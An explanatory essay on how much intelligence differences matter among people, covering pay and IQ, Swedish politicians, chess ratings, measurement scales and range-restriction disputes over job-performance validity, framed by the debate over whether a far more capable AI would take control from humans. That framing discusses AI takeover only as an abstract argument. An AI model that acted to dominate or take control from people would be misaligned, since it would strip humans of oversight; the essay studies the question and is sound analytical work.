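# How much differences in intelligence matter between people, and what this implies about much larger gaps

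## The argument to be judged and the terms it uses

Intelligence, as psychologists measure it, is what tests of reasoning, vocabulary, number and spatial sense have in common. People who do well on one of these tests tend to do well on the others, and researchers call the shared part cognitive ability. An IQ score shows where a person ranks on it compared with other people. Test makers set the average at 100 and the standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores spread, at 15 points. About two thirds of people score within one standard deviation of the average, between 85 and 115. Roughly one person in fifty scores 130 or higher, at least two standard deviations above the average.

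People who score high on intelligence tests earn somewhat more than others and hold somewhat better positions, but they do not rule society. Some writers conclude that intelligence is never decisive, and that even a far more intelligent being would have only a modest advantage. Others reply that people are too similar in intelligence for its full effect to show, so we can learn little from human history about what a much larger gap would do. The current dispute developed largely in arguments about the risks of advanced AI, though most of the evidence concerns people's pay, jobs and offices. The dispute is about differences between individuals, not between population groups.

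### What high ability brings

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace of AI Impacts looked for holes in the argument that AI systems more capable than people would take control from them. Grace questioned the assumption that the cleverer side wins, and gave several examples for the sceptical side. People with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Elected politicians are only slightly cleverer than the public. Mensa, the society for people who score in the top 2 percent on IQ tests, is not a major force in the world. Writers, actors and comedians sometimes grow very rich by displaying their cleverness, while scientists and engineers, who use theirs to make choices about the world, seldom do. If intelligence were so useful for strategy, one would expect using it to make choices to pay at least as well as displaying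 it. Grace conceded that the difference in earnings might only reflect which fields give nearly all the rewards to a few winners.

The pay figures match those in Ohio State University's *You Don't Have To Be Smart To Be Rich, Study Finds* (2007), which announced a study by the economist Jay Zagorsky. The study used data on 7,403 Americans who had taken the US military's aptitude test and been interviewed repeatedly since 1979 for a national survey. In the 2004 round, each additional IQ point was associated with $202 to $616 more income a year, and multiplying by thirty points gives Grace's range. Zagorsky (2007), *Do you have to be smart to be rich?*, puts the lower figure at $234, with other factors held constant. Zagorsky found no distinguishable relationship between IQ and wealth, meaning what people own rather than what they earn.

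A slope is how much an outcome changes for a fixed change in ability, such as dollars per IQ point. A correlation measures how closely two quantities move together in a given group, on a scale from -1 to 1, where 0 means no straight-line relationship. In Zagorsky's data, intelligence scores and later income correlated at 0.30, according to a psychology textbook from Macmillan. High scorers earned more on average, but many people earned more than others who had outscored them. If luck, family and choice of career make incomes vary widely, the correlation will be low even if each IQ point brings a good deal of money. The dispute is fundamentally about slopes, so it is a problem that much of the research reports correlations.

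Sweden has unusually good data on politicians because its military tested about 90 percent of the men born between 1951 and 1980, most of them at 18. Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017) matched those scores to election records in *Who Becomes a Politician?*. Mayors scored 0.68 standard deviations above the average man and members of parliament about 0.84 above, or around 110 and 113 on an IQ scale. The average member of parliament therefore scored higher than roughly four men in five, which seems more than a "slight" shift, though most of the men who scored higher still hold no office. Medical doctors had the highest scores of any profession in the comparison, and lawyers and academic social scientists also outscored the mayors.

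Mensa is the weakest of Grace's examples. It is mostly a social club, so its lack of power is weak evidence of what its members could do if they sought it. Also, the top 2 percent of Americans by intelligence is more than six million people, and they could not all be powerful however much intelligence helped. The examples show only that a gap of one or two standard deviations between people in the same society does not come close to determining who has money or office.

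### Two inferences from the same facts

The sceptical reading can be set out as follows.

**Inference A**

1. Among people, higher ability brings only modest gains in income, position and power.
2. The gains stay modest when the gap in ability is much larger than any gap between people.
3. So ability is not decisive, even across a very large gap.

Grace's own position is more careful than this. Grace listed other things that help in gaining power (money, social standing, allies, evident trustworthiness, freedom from discrimination) and asked why a difference in intelligence should eventually outweigh differences in all of these. Grace knew of no reason to think it would. This objection is that an argument is missing, and it could be fair even if the conclusion of Inference A turned out to be false.

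The opposing reading accepts the same facts about pay and politicians.

**Inference B**

1. People are close together in ability, compared with the gaps that could exist.
2. When two sides are close in ability, other advantages decide between them.
3. The advantage that ability gives keeps growing as the gap grows.
4. So a large enough gap could be decisive, although gaps between people are not.

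Kelsey Piper illustrated this argument with a family example in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review of a book on superhuman AI by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Parents have a massive advantage over small children in experience and planning. A five-year-old who plots to trap a parent in a bedroom and eat ice cream will fail, because the child does not know what trapping an adult would take. Piper argued that a being with a comparable advantage over adults would defeat their plans just as easily. The example mixes intelligence with other advantages, however. The parent is also bigger and has the money and the car keys, and much of the planning advantage comes from thirty years of seeing things go wrong.

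Readers of The Argument debated this under the review. One of them stated Inference B almost exactly, saying that someone with an IQ of 130 may plan no better than someone at 120, but almost certainly plans better than someone at 80. A critic replied that planning well is different from getting your way, since many academics are much cleverer than the people who run the country and get almost nothing for it. The critic also gave a counterexample to Piper's example of parents. The critic's five-year-old cannot trick the critic, but the child is far cleverer than the family's cats and doesn't have the hold over them that a parent has over a child. So some gaps in intelligence matter a great deal while others just as large do not, and we can't tell which ones matter from a general statement about intelligence.

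The gap in the first reader's example, from 80 to 130, is fifty points, or more than three standard deviations, and both scores belong to ordinary people. If Inference B is right, its effects should start to appear between people who are far apart in ability. Researchers can check for these effects without waiting for a superhuman mind.

### Whether people really are close together

The first premise of Inference B draws heavily on Yudkowsky, who placed the village idiot and Einstein almost side by side on a line of possible minds in *My Childhood Role Model* (Read the Sequences). His reason, given in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*, was that sexual reproduction reshuffles genes in every generation, so complex mental machinery cannot exist in only a few people. On this argument, Einstein must have had very nearly the same brain design as everyone else.

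That may well be true of the design, but we can infer little about performance from it. AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* uses the analogy of a yard full of rocket cars that all look basically the same. Some can go a few hundred miles an hour and others barely move, because some are better-made copies of the same design. People could differ in the same way.

Grace anticipated the claim that humans are near-identical and answered it with evidence from chess. The difference between two chess players' Elo ratings predicts how they will score against each other, and a player rated 400 points higher is expected to score about ten times as much as the opponent. Grace put the distance between the best and worst human players at about 2,000 points. For the distance between amateur play and random moves, Grace had only guesses from a question-and-answer site, which ranged from 400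 to 2,800 points. The second piece of evidence was that chess machines took around four decades to cross the human range, reaching amateur level in the 1950s and beating the world champion in 1997. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* uses a similar measure, treating the distance between two levels of ability as the difficulty of building a machine that gets from one to the other.

If Grace is right, Inference B loses its justification. The human range would be wide, the differences in power across it would still be modest, and the slope would have stayed shallow over a long stretch. But the chess figures are uncertain. The stretch below amateur play is a fifth of the human range if it is 400 points, and larger than the entire range if it is 2,800.

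Chess also poses a problem for Grace's side. Some people are rated 2,000 points above others, and at that gap the weaker player is expected to score about one point in a hundred thousand games. Both players start with the same pieces, and neither can bring money or allies to the board. Practice accounts for part of the gap, so a chess rating is not a measure of cognitive ability. Still, the example suggests that differences between people can be decisive when other advantages are equal. Those advantages are almost never equal in contests for pay and office, which may partly explain why the slopes there are modest.

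### What each inference needs

Inference A holds only if the slope stays shallow beyond the human range. The data on Swedish politicians and American pay cannot show this directly, because they cover only humans. Inference B holds only if the human range is narrow and the slope continues beyond it. If the range is narrow but the slope goes flat just above the most intelligent people, the sceptics' conclusion would still be right.

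Zagorsky's slope gives at most $18,500 a year for thirty IQ points. If the same slope persisted over a gap of 300 points, it would give $60,000 to $185,000 a year. (This is only an illustration, because IQ scores rank people against other people, and a score of 400 has no real meaning.) A pay gap of that size is a lot of money, but it would not amount to domination. So an unchanging slope in pay would not be enough to support the stronger versions of Inference B, which require an outcome in which small advantages build on one another, a contest that the better side wins outright, or a slope that gets steeper.

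A threshold is a level of ability at which the slope changes sharply. For example, if extra ability helped a company's founder little below some score and a great deal above it, that score would be a threshold. One kind of threshold is a ceiling, above which more ability adds little or nothing. In Grace's example of tic-tac-toe, anyone who has worked the game out can always force at least a draw, and a genius can do no better. Another kind is a floor, below which success is very unlikely whatever a person's other strengths. The Swedish military set a strict floor for leadership positions. According to Dal Bó and colleagues, it interviewed conscripts for these positions only if they scored 5 or more on the nine-point cognitive scale, which excluded the lowest 40 percent however mature or energetic they were. A floor does not imply a ceiling, so a conscript who met the Swedish minimum might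 still have gained from a higher score.

One of The Argument's readers described the issue as a graph, with intelligence on the horizontal axis and the power to get things done on the vertical. The main question is whether the line keeps climbing well past the human level or flattens soon after, and the reader thought flattening more plausible. Another reader doubted that the line always rises even among people, on the grounds that the cleverest have never been the most powerful. That proves less than it seems to, because power can rise with intelligence on average even if the cleverest person is far from the most powerful.

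Both inferences also assume that intelligence can be measured on a single scale. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues against treating it as a single linear quantity, because excellent results on one kind of task, such as an IQ test, do not justify assuming broad ability on other kinds. The assumption is fairly safe for people, because human abilities tend to be correlated. It is much less safe for animals and machines, and any evidence about very large gaps has to come from them.

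### The order of the steps

The scale has to come first, because "people are close together" has no definite meaning until somebody says whether closeness is a matter of brain design, test scores or results. The correlations come next. A correlation shrinks when the people in a study differ little in ability, an effect known as range restriction. After correcting for this as far as possible, one can compare how much ability, family background, character, position and luck each contribute. Planning and foresight need separate treatment, because Piper's argument about parents and children depends on them more than on pay or rank. The thresholds, both floors and ceilings, come after that. They show whether the effect of additional ability already changes within the human range.

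It makes sense to look beyond that range only after this. The obvious place to look first is the gap between humans and other animals, though people owe much of their success to knowledge they share and accumulate, not just to individual intelligence. The other source of evidence is machines that outperform the best people. Extrapolation comes last because it takes its slope from the earlier steps and depends on headroom, meaning how far anyone or anything could outdo the best people at a given task. Tic-tac-toe has no headroom, but nobody has a comparably clear answer for business, science or war.

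## Choosing a scale for the gap between people

Whether two people are close together depends on the scale. *Productivity of a Scientist*, a chapter of the book *The Science of Science*, uses the 100 metres at the 2016 Olympics to show how close the best runners are to each other. Usain Bolt won in 9.81 seconds and Justin Gatlin came second in 9.89. The gap is less than 1 percent when measured in seconds, but one to zero when measured in gold medals. People can at least use a stopwatch to agree on which runner was faster and by how many seconds. Intelligence has no comparable measure, and people on both sides of the dispute have used different scales for it, often without saying so.

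### What IQ points measure

Psychologists sort scales by what arithmetic makes sense with their numbers, using a scheme S. S. Stevens published in 1946. An ordinal scale gives only an order, like places in a race. An interval scale also has equal steps, like degrees Celsius, but its zero is arbitrary. A ratio scale has a true zero, like weight, so one thing can be twice as heavy as another. Russell Warne, chief scientist at Riot IQ, a company that sells intelligence tests, explains that IQ is not a ratio scale, because a score of zero would not mean a total absence of intelligence.

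An IQ score measures how rare a person's result is. On a bell curve, about one person in 2,300 scores 150 or more. A person with an IQ of 150 does not have 50 percent more intelligence than a person with an IQ of 100, because that percentage comes entirely from the decision to set the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15. If test makers had chosen 500 and 100 instead, the same two people would score 833 and 500, and the gap would be 67 percent.

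Psychologists disagree about whether IQ points are equal steps. Warne treats them as equal, so that going from 80 to 90 is the same increase in intelligence as going from 110 to 120. Michell (2012), in *Alfred Binet and the Concept of Heterogeneous Orders*, argues that nobody has established this, and quotes Alfred Binet, who built the first intelligence scale. Binet wrote that his scale ranked people rather than strictly measuring their intelligence, although he thought this was as good as a measure for practical purposes. Michell compares ability to the security of prisons. One prison can be more secure than another, but what makes it more secure may differ from grade to grade (better locks at one level, more guards at the next), in which case there is no common unit. Solving harder problems might likewise take different skills rather than more of the same skill. Michell seems right that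 equal steps are an assumption, because test makers usually get a bell curve of scores by converting people's ranks into one, and this would work whatever the underlying spread looked like.

The type of scale matters when comparing two gaps. Beaujean's *Unmuddled Measurement* lists the changes that each type allows. On an interval scale, one may multiply every number by a positive constant and add another constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. A gap twice as large as another stays twice as large. On an ordinal scale, one may change the numbers in any way that keeps their order, so a gap half the size of its neighbour can become ten times as large.

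### The village idiot and Einstein

The best-known picture in this dispute, Yudkowsky's line of possible minds, has no units. In a 2008 essay hosted on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky called it parochial to think of intelligence as running only from the village idiot to Einstein, and drew a longer line. It has a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein near the left end, with the last two almost touching, and continues far to the right. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram at a conference in 2006 and objected that Einstein should be far off to the right.

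Yudkowsky's main reason was that Einstein and the village idiot have brains of the same design. Both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and any genetic differences between them are minor adjustments to that design. They differ much more from a chimpanzee. One could in principle count differences in design, so this claim does have a unit, but as with the rocket cars, a shared design is a poor guide to performance. AI Impacts also gives a biological reason to expect differences in ability. Harmful mutations appear in every generation, and if enough of them affect the brain, people will vary noticeably.

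Yudkowsky added that a chimpanzee could not tell Einstein from the village idiot. That is probably true, but it depends on what chimpanzees can notice, not on how much the two people differ. Someone who has never played chess cannot tell a good club player from the world champion by watching them, even though the champion would win nearly every game.

The most interesting reason is that minds may be able to get much smarter than Einstein's. Human brains evolved for hunting deer and arguing over who gets the meat, Yudkowsky wrote, and they need full concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers without paper. It is amazing that anyone managed to do physics with one, and a mind designed for the job could presumably do far better. Yudkowsky filled the right-hand end of the line with superminds from science fiction, and admitted that this was generalising from fiction. The argument does not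 depend on the village idiot being close to Einstein, since the range above them could be enormous even if they were far apart.

### The case for a wide range

In *The range of human intelligence*, AI Impacts argued that the range of human performance is large compared with the range below it. Part of its evidence on scientific output came from William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor who later became notorious for advocating eugenics. He found that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive, who were also the most numerous. Shockley's *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (1957) also reported that, at the extremes, some people published at least fifty times as fast as others. Differences in how fast people run a mile or speak are much smaller.

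AI Impacts also pointed to the Putnam, a six-hour mathematics competition for university students in North America. In one year a third of the entrants scored zero and somebody scored 100. Results looked similar in December 2025, when the top score was 110 out of 120. The median was 2, according to the Mathematical Association of America's (MAA) *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition*, and about 1,700 of the 4,329 entrants scored zero, judging by the rank table in MAA's *2025 Putnam Announcement of Winners* (2026). In chess, the 2,000-point human range runs from about 800 for a beginner to about 2800 for the world champion, which AI Impacts called a conservative estimate.

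AI Impacts suggested, based on large multiples like Shockley's, that the distance from mediocre ability to genius is many times larger than the whole distance below mediocre. This follows if we measure distance by subtracting one person's output from another's. If a mediocre scientist writes one paper and a top scientist writes ten, the top scientist is nine papers above the mediocre one, who is one paper above zero. But Shockley recommended using the logarithm of output, because the logarithms form a bell curve. On that scale every tenfold increase is one equal step, so the top scientist is one step above the mediocre one, who is infinitely far above someone who publishes nothing. The same publication records can therefore support either a wide human range or a narrow one, depending on the scale.

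### Two theories that are really one

Some critics of Yudkowsky's diagram have made this point in a general form. Suppose one person thinks Einstein was barely more intelligent than the village idiot, but that scientific output rises so steeply with intelligence that a tiny difference has huge effects. Another thinks Einstein was vastly more intelligent, and that output is proportional to intelligence. They may be describing the same theory in different units, even though they seem to disagree completely. The numbers in this table are invented.

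| | Chimpanzee | Village idiot | Average person | Einstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability, scale 1 | 5 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| Ability, scale 2 | 0.00001 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Scientific output | 0.00001 | 1 | 10 | 100 |

On scale 1, each extra point of ability multiplies output by ten. The chimpanzee is five points below the village idiot, and Einstein is only two points above, which is roughly Yudkowsky's picture. On scale 2, output equals ability. The chimpanzee is about one point below the village idiot, and Einstein is ninety-nine points above, which is Hofstadter's picture. Both scales put the four in the same order and give the same output for each of them, so no experiment could favour either scale.

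Let f(x) be the output of a person of ability x. If we relabel ability as u = g(x), where g is any increasing function, output becomes f(g⁻¹(u)) and every prediction stays the same. In the table, g(x) = 10^(x−10), which turns an exponential curve into a straight line.

This undermines every claim about distance alone. Neither "Einstein and the village idiot are close together" nor "they are far apart" means anything without a unit. So the first premise of Inference B, that people are close together compared with the gaps that could exist, is incomplete. The idea that the benefits of ability get steeper at higher levels has the same problem, because relabelling the scale can straighten a steepening curve or bend a straight one. Researchers can still report a slope per IQ point, since the IQ scale is a fixed convention, but a change in that slope along the scale might come from the convention.

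Claims about outcomes don't depend on which scale we use for ability. Einstein produces a hundred times as much as the village idiot on both scales. Claims about how people rank don't depend on the scale either. Nor do claims that an outcome stops rising entirely above some level of ability, because relabelling ability cannot turn a flat line into a rising one. We can also compare two outcomes for the same people. If one researcher publishes ten times as much as another and earns twice as much, both facts hold however we measure their abilities.

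The objection does not apply if somebody fixes the unit of ability without looking at the outcome. Whether small differences in ability have disproportionately large effects is then a real question. In Shockley's model, they do. A scientist has to clear eight hurdles to publish a paper: find a good problem, make progress on it, recognise a worthwhile result, know when to stop and write it up, write adequately, make use of criticism, submit the paper and revise it. If the chances of clearing each hurdle are independent, output is proportional to their product. *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot*, a blog post by an ecologist, calculates that someone 50 percent better than average at every hurdle would publish almost 26 times as much as the average, because 1.5^8 is about 25.6. One could test this by measuring people's success at each hurdle separately and checking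 whether the product predicts their output.

It would be better to replace "people are close together" with a claim about how much better than the best people anything could do at a given task, and what that would win. Yudkowsky's remark about mental arithmetic is nearly in this form. AI Impacts' evidence does not address such a claim, because its page deliberately leaves aside how far above people the possible range extends.

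### Rank, output, error rate and winning chance

Rank is the safest scale for comparing people with each other because it needs no unit, but it doesn't measure the size of a difference. In the 2025 Putnam, where a complete solution earns 10 points, an entrant with 0 points placed 2,618th and an entrant with 10 placed 1,375th. Going from 0 to 10 points therefore moved an entrant up 1,243 places. Going from 10 points to the top score of 110 took the equivalent of ten more complete solutions but moved an entrant up only 1,374 places, so by rank alone the two improvements look about the same size.

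Rank also doesn't show how far ahead the best is, since a being would come first whether it was slightly or far better than everyone else. Some researchers have tried to make rank more informative by using its logarithm. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) sets out levels of difficulty for 18 kinds of demand. As a rule of thumb, each level makes success about ten times rarer, so very roughly one person in ten can do a task at level 1 and one in a hundred can do a task at level 2.

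*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) checked this against results from school surveys and reasoning tests, using language models to estimate how the whole world population would have done. The factor varied between abilities rather than staying at ten. It was around 32 for volume (how much material a task involves), 17 for attention and 5 for knowledge. For comprehension it was about 1, meaning that harder levels hardly reduced the share of people who succeeded. These figures are rough because they rest on the models' estimates, but they suggest that the size of a two-level gap depends heavily on the ability. Even a perfect version of the scale would end just below level 10, where only one of the world's eight billion people could do the task, so it could not assign a level to tasks that nobody can do.

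Output has a true zero, so ratios make sense, and it is the natural scale for measuring what a person adds to the world. But the size of the ratio depends heavily on the task. According to a 1936 review, David Wechsler's *The Range of Human Capacities* compared people near the bottom with people near the top on measures such as height, running 60 metres, sorting cards and memory span. The ratios were seldom much above three to one. Wechsler also included IQ, where a ratio means little. Shockley's hurdles may explain why ratios are small for simple acts and enormous for scientific papers, since producing a paper involves many more steps that can go wrong than sorting a card does.

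Counting papers can also mislead because papers differ in how much knowledge they contain. *Productivity of a Scientist* notes that lab technicians in some fields have their names on hundreds of papers without being the source of the ideas. Readers of the ecologist's post also objected that researchers who do well early get more money and collaborators, and so publish more. This could lead a few researchers to publish far more than the rest even if everyone started out equally able.

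Pay has the opposite problem, because it can understate differences in output. Shockley observed that the best-paid researchers earned at most 50 to 100 percent more than their colleagues, although their output differed by far more. If other employers also pay people more equally than they produce, Zagorsky's modest income gain per IQ point understates how much more people with higher IQs produce, though it would still be a fair measure of how much richer they get.

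Error rate suits tasks with right and wrong answers. Going from 90 to 99 percent correct can be described as a gain of nine percentage points or a tenfold cut in errors, and which description is more useful depends on what the answers are for. In a quiz the difference is slight. In a plan with a hundred steps, where any mistake makes the whole plan fail, someone who gets each step right 99 percent of the time succeeds in 37 percent of attempts, while someone at 90 percent succeeds about three times in 100,000.

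The spread of scores also depends on how hard the questions are. Putnam problems are so difficult that many good mathematics students score zero. If the same students took a school arithmetic test, nearly all of them would get almost everything right, and the spread would nearly vanish. The Putnam scores therefore show that a very hard test can separate able people, but the distance from 0 to 110 depends a lot on the choice of problems.

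Winning chance is the scale closest to what the dispute is about, because domination means winning nearly every time. Chess players' Elo ratings turn it into a number. If one player's rating is D points higher than the other's, that player's expected score per game is

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A gap of 200 points gives an expected score of 76 percent, a gap of 400 gives 91 percent and a gap of 800 gives 99 percent. Only the difference between the ratings enters the formula, so the zero is arbitrary, and a champion on 2800 is not three and a half times as good as a beginner on 800. The steps are equal in a useful sense, however, because a 200-point gap predicts the same result between two beginners as between two masters. Actual games fit the formula only approximately.

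The drawback is that the chance of winning depends on the contest as well as the players. Suppose a coin toss decided half of all chess games. A player 800 points ahead would then score about 75 percent instead of 99, as if the lead were less than 200 points. Repetition has the opposite effect. A player who wins 76 percent of single games would win a best-of-eleven match about 97 percent of the time, if we ignore draws. Elections and business ventures involve a lot of luck, and people can't repeat them many times in quick succession. So a large difference in skill could produce a fairly small difference in how often each person wins, and we couldn't tell from the results alone whether the skill gap was small or luck played a large part.

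### How much of the spread is training

All four scales measure performance, which depends on training as well as ability. AI Impacts acknowledged that it did not know how much of the differences it listed came from general cognitive ability and how much from learning, other skills or traits such as persistence. This uncertainty seriously weakens the case for a wide range. A chess player rated 800 may have started last month, while one rated 2800 has studied the game for most of their life. Shockley's hurdles include determination to submit a paper and willingness to revise it, which intelligence tests don't measure.

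Putnam results also reflect both ability and preparation. In 2024 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology supplied 222 of the 3,988 entrants, less than 6 percent, and took 69 of the top 100 places, according to MIT News' *Five years, five triumphs*. MIT probably both attracts the most able young mathematicians and prepares them better. Other universities prepare their students too. Stanford, for example, runs a seminar for the competition, according to Stanford Mathematics' *Putnam Competition Results 2025*. Schooling can shift whole populations even further. A thousand years ago most adults could not read or do written arithmetic, and now most can, though the brain has presumably not changed much.

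Subtracting everything due to training would understate ability, because able people tend to gain more from each hour of practice, and doing well encourages them to practise more. The share due to training also depends on who is being compared. Differences in practice explain less among professionals who have all practised for decades than between a professional and a beginner. So the 2,000 points between a chess beginner and the champion probably far overstate the range of ability, but removing a fixed percentage for training would not give the true range.

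A better way to compare people is to test them before they train for something and then look at how they do years later. The Swedish data on politicians come close to this, because most of the politicians took the military test well before their political careers.

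## Reading correlations when people are similar

Most research on ability and success covers people already selected by a school, an employer or a profession, who tend to be more alike in ability than people in general. A weak correlation in such a group may mean that ability matters little, but it may also be weak only because the people in the group have similar ability, a problem called range restriction.

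### Height among basketball players

Height helps basketball players rebound (catch the ball after a missed shot). Nylon Calculus' *More on the NBA Draft and why the tallest men can’t dribble* (2017) points out that an analyst who looks only at players 6 feet 10 inches or taller will find a smaller effect of height than one who includes shorter players. Players in the first group are all very tall, so timing, strength and positioning account for more of the differences in their rebounding. The smaller effect doesn't mean that a man of average height could rebound as well as they do.

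The square of a correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that another accounts for. *Correlation in restricted ranges of data*, a note in a medical journal, illustrates this with body mass index (weight relative to height) and abdominal girth. Among patients with similar body mass indexes, differences in the index account for less of the variation in girth, so the correlation falls. It reaches zero when every patient has the same index. In this simple case, the slope of the line that best fits the data stays the same as the range narrows, apart from chance, so an extra point on the index still goes with the same extra girth.

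### The formula for a narrower group

Let r be the correlation in the full range of people, and let u be the group's spread in ability divided by the full spread. The correlation within the group is then

r' = ru/√(1 − r² + r²u²).

When ability and the outcome are measured in standard deviations of the full population, the outcome equals r times ability, plus scatter from everything else with a variance of 1 − r². In the narrower group, the scatter is unchanged, but ability adds only r²u² to the variance of the outcome. The fraction is the spread in outcomes that comes from ability divided by the total spread.

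Suppose r is 0.8 in the full population and the group's spread in ability is 30 percent of the population's. The top of the fraction is 0.24 and the bottom is √(0.36 + 0.0576), or about 0.65, so the correlation falls to about 0.37. Ability accounts for 64 percent of the variation in outcomes in the full population but only 14 percent in the group, although an extra point of ability brings the same gain in both.

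Researchers often use the formula in reverse, to estimate the correlation in the full range from the correlation in a selected group. In the example, a correlation of 0.37 in the selected group gives an estimate of 0.8 for the full range. If the group had shown a correlation of 0.1, the estimate would be 0.32, and if it had shown a correlation of zero, the estimate would also be zero.

The formula's two main assumptions are that the relationship between ability and the outcome is a straight line, and that the scatter around the line is equally wide at every level of ability. *Predictive validities* (2009), a critique of research on admissions tests, adds that the errors must be independent, and warns that corrected figures are untrustworthy until someone tests the assumptions. For example, if outcomes are more predictable in the group studied than elsewhere, the corrected correlation will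 be too high.

*Range restriction, admissions criteria, and correlation studies of standardized tests* (Small, 2017) gives an example in which the straight-line assumption fails. Among college students of the usual age, age has little to do with running speed, although toddlers and people in their eighties run more slowly than healthy twenty-year-olds. Speed rises with age and later falls, so no correction to the students' data could recover the full pattern. The same problem would arise if extra ability made little difference above some level, because a study of people above that level would give a shallow slope and the correction formula would extend that slope to everyone below.

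### When selection changes the slope too

The National Basketball Association (NBA) as a whole is a more complicated example. Its players vary a lot in height, since a guard may be a foot shorter than a centre. Yet *Berkson's Bias* (2026), a SCORE Network teaching module on selection, reports that taller players tend to have worse offensive ratings, a measure of scoring efficiency. Teams choose players for skill as well as height, and a short man needs exceptional skill to get into the league, where a very tall man can get in with less. Among the men who make it, the shorter ones therefore tend to be more skilled.

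As Nylon Calculus notes, this differs from range restriction because it can make two traits look opposed when they are unrelated in the wider population. Suppose performance is height plus skill, in equal parts, and the two are unrelated among all men. If a league takes the best 10 percent of men, height and skill will correlate at about −0.71 inside the league, and each extra inch of height will go with only 29 percent as much extra performance as it does among all men. So a slope is fairly reliable when a group was selected on the cause alone, but not when employers or voters chose people for their overall promise.

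Adjusting for past performance can hide a cause in a similar way. Scientific American's *What Predicts NBA Success?* describes research in which arm span and agility predicted how early teams drafted a player. After the researchers adjusted for earlier performance, physique did not separate productive professionals from unproductive ones. But a player's college record already reflects his arm span, so this isn't good evidence that arm span is useless.

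Small simulated the problem for American physics students applying to doctoral programmes. Each simulated student had a test score and an amount of research experience, which contributed equally to later performance, and chance accounted for half the variation. The programmes admitted about 23 percent. Selection weakened the correlations between the students' traits and their later performance, and when admissions committees gave the traits the wrong weights, a correlation could turn negative. Small was responding to critics who had pointed to successful astronomers with low scores on a graduate admissions test. We would expect to find such people if several traits matter and strength in one can make up for weakness in another.

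This also weakens the argument that intelligence matters little because some powerful people have only ordinary intelligence. Most of them presumably had other advantages, so their success is compatible with intelligence having a large effect.

### How the estimate for job performance reached 0.51

Psychologists have argued about range restriction most fiercely in research on hiring. In a typical study, workers take a test of cognitive ability, their supervisors rate their job performance, and researchers correlate the two. In a 1998 summary, Frank Schmidt and John Hunter put the correlation at 0.51, which became the standard figure. They took it from Hunter's 1983 analysis of studies using the US Employment Service's General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB).

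The figure includes two corrections, one of which is for errors in the supervisors' ratings. When two supervisors rate the same workers, their ratings correlate at only about 0.52 to 0.60, so each rating partly reflects the supervisor. Dividing the raw correlation by the square root of this agreement gives an estimate of how well the test would predict an error-free rating. This raises the correlation by 29 percent if the agreement is 0.60 and by 39 percent if it is 0.52.

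The other correction is for range restriction. Employers want to know how well a test would predict performance among everyone who applies, but they only have ratings for the people they hired. The correction therefore depends on how much more the applicants varied than the workers. Hunter put the workers' spread at 67 percent of the applicants'. With that ratio and an agreement of 0.60, a raw correlation of 0.28 becomes 0.36 after the first correction and 0.50 after the second, so nearly half of the final estimate comes from the corrections.

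*Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) argued that the second correction was much too large. Hunter had no data on applicants, so he pooled the workers from all the jobs and used the spread of their scores instead. About 80 percent of the studies had tested people already in their jobs, whose employers had not used the GATB to choose them.

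How much hiring narrows the spread of test scores depends heavily on how the employer chooses. If an employer hires the top 30 percent of applicants by test score, the spread among those hired falls to 52 percent of the applicants' spread. If the employer hires the same share through interviews, and interview results correlate with test scores at 0.5, the spread falls only to 90 percent. Sackett and colleagues found no common hiring method that correlated with ability tests much above 0.5. The spread would fall to Hunter's 67 percent only if the method correlated with the test at 0.9 or more and the employer rejected most applicants.

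They found the same problem in a review of European studies, which had adjusted a raw correlation of 0.29 up to 0.62. The reviewers had estimated range restriction from 20 studies and applied that estimate to all 120, although 78 percent of the studies covered current employees.

Sackett and colleagues corrected for range restriction only where they had trustworthy information about the applicants. They had none for ability tests, so they corrected those correlations only for errors in the ratings. They averaged two sets of GATB studies with the European review and a British one, and got a raw correlation of 0.24 and a corrected one of 0.31.

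### The replies

Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, argued that a correlation of 0.9 between the hiring method and ability is not implausible, that employers who hire 30 percent of applicants or fewer are not unusual, and that the method behind the 2022 calculations understates how much restriction weakens correlations. Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2023), in *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis*, replied that they favour correcting for restriction whenever the necessary information exists. They accepted that some workplaces have severe restriction, but doubted that most of the studies came from such workplaces.

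Ones and Viswesvaran (2023), in *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, objected that hiring is only one of the things that make workers similar. Employers also dismiss some of the weakest workers and promote some of the best, and the top candidates often turn down the job. If workers vary less than applicants for any reason, a correction is necessary. They also argued that Hunter had used the actual spreads in the GATB manual, while his critics had relied on theory. They rejected the idea that leaving the correlation uncorrected is prudent, because a deliberately low estimate is still biased.

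Other defenders of the higher figure disagree about what could have narrowed the spread so much. Kulikowski (2023), in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, argues that people move towards jobs that suit their ability, so workers in one occupation are similar even if nobody tested them. Cucina and Hayes (2023), in *Rumors of general mental ability’s demise are the next red herring*, doubt that people sort themselves this way, because they are poor judges of their own ability. They also found that only 4 percent of the GATB studies covered jobs that required a degree. If neither sorting nor education made these workers so similar, it is hard to see what else could have.

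The best evidence on Hunter's ratio comes from data he did not use. Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2023), in *A reply to commentaries on “Revisiting the design of selection systems”*, repeated his analysis on a newer set of GATB studies covering about 38,000 people, roughly as many as the older set. They estimated that applicants varied only 6 percent more than workers. Two other researchers had gone back to hundreds of the original technical reports for the older studies and got a ratio of 0.77, compared with Hunter's 0.67. Applicants for any one job vary about 10 percent less than the whole workforce, and adjusting for this raises the ratio to 0.86.

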